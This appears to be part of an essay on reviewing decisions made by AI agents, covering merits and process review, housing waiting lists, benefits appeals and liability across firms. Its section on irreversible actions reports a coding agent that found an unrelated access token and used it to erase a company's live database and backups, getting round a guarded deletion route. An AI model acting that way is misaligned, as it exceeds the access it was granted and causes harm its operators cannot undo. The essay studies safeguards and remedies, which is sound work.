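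Suppose a man applies for a licence to open a bar. An agent recommends refusal because of 40 noise complaints at the address, and an official refuses. The complaints were about a nightclub that closed two years earlier. The man challenges the official's decision on the ground that it relied on a flawed recommendation. A tribunal can disregard the complaints and decide for itself whether a bar suits the street. If no tribunal has that power, a judge can send the case back, and an official may well grant the licence once the complaints are set aside.

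A second look by the same official is worth little if the official always follows the agent. Caputo suggests random audits to find officials who never reject a recommendation, or who approve recommendations faster than anyone could read the files. For the most serious decisions, he would require officials to write their own reasons instead of clicking to accept or reject.

The waiting list is the hardest of the six. Suppose 1,000 families are waiting for 50 council flats a year, and an agent ranks a family 140th when it should be 45th. The family will wait nearly three years instead of one. Nobody has sent the family a letter, and a place on a list may not count as a reviewable decision, so neither kind of review is likely to begin.

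If the family finds out and wins on the merits, the 95 families from 45th to 139th each move down one place. The family that was 50th loses this year's flat without having had a say. For this reason, under the Administrative Review Council's 1999 guidelines, merits review may be unsuitable when a decision shares out a limited resource. The Attorney-General's Department's *Administrative Review Council publications* still lists the guidelines as good policy. The council allocating the flats should first tell every family its points and its place. If the agent made the same mistake for more than one family, the council should then rank everyone again and hold back a few flats until it has finished.

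### Sorting decisions into types

Caputo divides the work of American agencies into three types. Some decisions, such as those on benefit claims, apply settled criteria to large numbers of people. Technical rules, such as air quality standards, depend on scientific evidence that judges cannot easily assess. Other decisions trade one value against another, such as lower emissions against economic output. Caputo thinks procedural review can work for the routine cases, though too few of them reach court. It works less well for technical rules, and it is least adequate for choices between values, because a good procedure cannot supply the authority that comes from an elected legislature.

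This is useful for agents because a single run may contain all three. On the waiting list, giving a family its points for overcrowding is routine, and a merits reviewer can correct mistakes. Predicting which families will soon be homeless is technical, and experts can test the predictions against what later happened. Whether a sick child should count for more than five years of waiting is a choice between values. Caputo warns that an AI system can hide such choices behind apparent neutrality, and he would require agencies to identify them and explain how they made them. An elected council should set that weight in public, and a tribunal should not quietly change it for one family.

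Caputo's division helps less with individual discretion. His routine type covers far more than payslips, since it includes whether an invention is obvious, a question on which two experts may easily disagree. Whether to waive the debt of a woman who stopped work to nurse a dying parent also involves values, but no legislature will debate her case, so she needs a reviewer who can weigh her circumstances. The types also don't address whether anyone can undo a decision, and they apply only to public bodies.

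### Actions that no review can undo

In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, was using the AI coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working on a test copy of the company's system when it ran into a problem with its login details. According to Brinsa's *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026), it then found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. The token worked on Railway, the cloud service that hosted PocketOS's data, and the agent used it to erase the storage volume containing the live database. The backups were erased too, and the company had a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

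Nobody argued that the deletion was right, so a merits reviewer would have had nothing to decide. A ruling that the agent had exceeded its instructions would not have restored the bookings. That required a surviving copy, and whether one existed depended on how Railway had built its service. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that customers who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it, while deletions requested by software took effect immediately. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to every deletion.

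Less than two weeks earlier, another customer had asked on Railway's support forum for any backup of a volume deleted on 13 April (*Postgress volume lost*). An employee replied that deletion through the software route was immediate and permanent. The thread does not mention an agent, but the customer's position would have been the same whether a person or an agent had made the mistake.

A human check before the action is another safeguard. One of Railway's commands for deleting files "refuses to run when invoked by an AI agent". But the PocketOS agent did its damage through an older route that lacked the website's protections, and restricting one command doesn't protect other routes. A delay on the deletion itself works whichever route the agent takes, but only if somebody notices in time. If an agent deletes a database at 6 p.m. on Friday and staff return at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later,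 a 48-hour delay has already expired.

The same applies to payments. If an agent sends 5,000 dollars to the wrong account and the recipient withdraws it, a reviewer can confirm the mistake but cannot retrieve the money. A bank could hold an agent's first payment to any new account for a day and alert the customer. Because this would delay urgent payments, such as one to an emergency plumber, the customer should be able to release the payment with her own login, which the agent must not have.

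### Keeping the old position during an appeal

If a decision is reversible, suspending it during the appeal can prevent most of the harm. In Germany, an objection generally suspends the decision, but in Australia, the person appealing has to ask the tribunal for a stay, so people who do not know about stays do not get one.

American law sometimes requires a hearing before the government acts and sometimes allows one afterwards. In *Goldberg v Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that New York could not stop welfare payments until it had given the recipient a hearing, because someone with no other income might have nothing to live on while she waited. In *Mathews v Eldridge* (1976), it let the government stop a man's disability benefits first and hear him afterwards. The Court weighed what he stood to lose, how likely a mistake was, how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk, and what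 they would cost the government. His benefits did not depend on financial need, so the Court thought he was less likely than a welfare recipient to be destitute.

In the benefits case, payments of 450 dollars a fortnight total 3,825 dollars over a 17-week review. If the agency keeps paying and she loses, she owes it that sum. If it stops paying and she wins, it owes her the same amount. The agency can wait for its money far more easily than she can.

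The main objection to paying people during an appeal is that they will appeal just to keep the money coming. At the appeal rates assumed earlier, and if every case were like hers, an agency that kept paying would advance about 37 million dollars a year to people who were not entitled to it, and some of them would never repay it. If AI made appeals easy to file, the figure would be 371 million. The agency can reduce that risk by deciding faster, without leaving anyone destitute. With a two-week review, the 371 million falls to about 44 million.

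Banks already use a version of this under Regulation E, the US rules on electronic payments. A bank generally has 10 business days to investigate an error that a customer reports, but can take up to 45 days if it credits the disputed money to the customer in the meantime.

Suspension helps only people who already have what the decision would take away. A man who is refused a bar licence gains nothing if a court suspends the refusal, because he still has no licence. He needs a fast decision, or perhaps a temporary licence.

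Compensation is the last resort, and neither merits review nor process review provides it well. A tribunal can restore the recipient's payment with arrears, but it will not usually cover the late fees on her rent. In judicial review, English judges award damages only if the person could have claimed them in an ordinary lawsuit. A law on automated decisions could require an agency that stopped someone's income by mistake to pay a fixed percentage, say 10%, on top of the arrears.

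### When several firms run the agents

The car rental businesses lost access to their bookings, but their contracts were with PocketOS, which had not asked anyone to delete anything. Four firms had some control over what happened.

| Firm | What it controlled | What could prevent or repair the harm |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The files and tokens within the agent's reach | Keep tokens for live data away from the agent |
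| Cursor's maker | The agent's tools and its requests for approval | Require a person's approval for any deletion |
| Anthropic | The model | Test and train it not to exceed its task |
| Railway | The deletion request and the backups | Restore the data and delay deletions |

Jeremy Crane, who founded PocketOS, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports his complaints that a single request could wipe a volume and its backups without confirmation, and that the access tokens were too powerful. Abdelwahab concedes that the token gave the widest access Railway offers, and that the steps for creating a token made this the easiest choice. Whoever was most to blame, only Railway could restore the data. Deciding whose act was wrong can take years, so a reviewer should first order whichever firm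 can repair the damage to do so, and let the firms divide the cost later.

There is still little law on whether an AI agent's action counts as its user's or its developer's. *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), decided by the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, concerned an assistant in Perplexity's web browser that shops on Amazon for its users. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on what to do next. Amazon argued that this made the assistant's actions Perplexity's. The judges held that, under a law against computer hacking, it was the user who accessed Amazon, with the assistant as a tool. They lifted an order against Perplexity and remarked that there was hardly any case law on responsibility for AI agents.

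WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), a law firm's summary, stresses that the ruling covers only access to computers and leaves other claims open. It also advises companies to avoid direct connections between their servers and the sites their agents use. That is sound legal advice, but it means a firm's engineers may be able to influence who is legally treated as having acted. The user, who probably knows nothing about the servers, may then have to answer for a mistake that only the firm could have prevented.

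Under existing American law, an AI agent cannot be legally responsible for the money it moves (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes*, 2026). Regulation E protects customers against unauthorised transfers, but generally not against transfers by a person to whom they gave access. If an agent counts as such a person, the customer may bear the loss. If the agent is only a tool, the payment may be treated as the customer's own. Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, calls the legal protections "murky". According to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026), California is examining whether major banks unfairly shift such losses to customers who gave agents access to their accounts.

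Regulators and courts can focus on the companies behind the software. Brinsa reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors. Brinsa expects responsibility to follow whoever wrote the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence. In *Mobley v Workday*, a federal judge in California let a job applicant sue Workday, which supplies screening software, because employers had allegedly given the company the task of rejecting applicants. In 2025 the judge allowed the age discrimination claim to go ahead on behalf of other older applicants too.

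In the benefits case, suppose a private contractor runs the recovery agent. The tribunal reviews the agency's debt decision, and its order binds the agency, but the contractor might keep collecting the 2,700 dollars until someone updates its records. The agency's contract should require the contractor to stop collecting within a day of any correction, return the money and pass the correction to everyone it told about the debt. The recipient should have to deal only with the agency, which chose the contractor and can enforce the contract. Caputo also recommends that such contracts give the government audit rights, access to data and the ability to change suppliers.

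### Combining the two models

Australia mostly puts merits review first and lets a court deal with legality afterwards. This order makes sense for a payslip, because the recipient gets her money sooner and the tribunal has already settled the facts if the case goes further. But people who win at the tribunal have no reason to go to court, so a court may never consider the unlawful practice behind their cases, as happened for years under Robodebt. An Australian tribunal can refer a question of law to the Federal Court during a case, and it should do so when many similar cases depend on the same legal point.

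Reviewers could also record the cause of every mistake they correct. If one in ten of the 24,000 people with duplicated payslips appealed over a year, about 46 appeals a week would involve the same fault, and a clerk with a spreadsheet would notice it within days. At Robodebt's rate of one appeal in 2,000, there would be 12 appeals a year, spread among reviewers who might never compare them.

Random merits checks solve that problem because they do not depend on appeals. But correcting the few duplicated payslips in a sample would leave nearly all of the 24,000 people with the wrong payment until the agency acted on the finding. Random checks are best for finding faults, which must then be remedied in some other way.

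A ruling on process can lead to fresh decisions for everyone affected if the law requires them. The judge then has to choose what happens to the existing decisions in the meantime. Caputo warns that setting aside every decision by a faulty system could leave millions of people in limbo, many of them unharmed by the fault. He generally prefers that judges send the decisions back to the agency but leave them in force until it has made new ones. He accepts that a judge may have to set them aside if the system systematically refused people who were eligible.

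The two invented schemes show why setting decisions aside suits some cases better than others. If a judge sets aside 24,000 benefit cuts, everyone returns at once to the old payment, which is what most of them should have had. If a judge sets aside the housing list, the council has no lawful way to give out flats, so they stay empty. It would be better to leave the list in force for two months and hold back some flats for families who move up the list.

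A benefits agency should probably use all of these. Quick merits review, with payments continuing in the meantime, would handle individual complaints. Checking a random sample of decisions would find faults that nobody reports, and if a fault affected many people, the agency would have to reopen their cases without waiting for a judge. That would leave the courts to decide whether the scheme is lawful and to act if the agency ignored its own findings. Shops and platforms aren't subject to judicial review, so an outside dispute body would have to hear individual cases, and a regulator would have to see the sample.

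### The case for relying mainly on one model

Anyone designing such a system with a limited budget has to decide which model should get most of the money.

People who contest a decision usually want a different outcome, and merits review can give them one. The recipient wants 500 dollars a fortnight, and a finding that the agency should have consulted her helps only if it leads to that payment. Merits review works against companies as well as agencies, and it does not require an explanation of the model. AI also weakens the old objection that merits review costs too much. Caputo argues that oversight of government turned to procedure because judges and legislators could not assess the substance of complex decisions themselves. If a reliable AI system can reread a whole file in minutes, there is less reason to review only the procedure.

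Merits reviewers apply the scheme's existing rules, so they cannot raise a lawful disability budget above what the formula allows. It is also not their role to decide whether the agency should have used an agent at all. An agency that relies on reviewers to catch its mistakes also has less reason to prevent them.

The case for process review is stronger for AI agents than it was for human officials. Caputo points out that when one of thousands of officials is biased, correcting that official's decision on appeal does little for anyone else. If one system makes all the decisions, an order to repair it changes every later case. Process review can also help people who do not know that anything has happened to them. None of the 1,000 families on the secret housing list could have asked for merits review of a ranking they had never seen. But a tenants' group that learned of the list could have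 asked a judge to make the council disclose how the ranking works.
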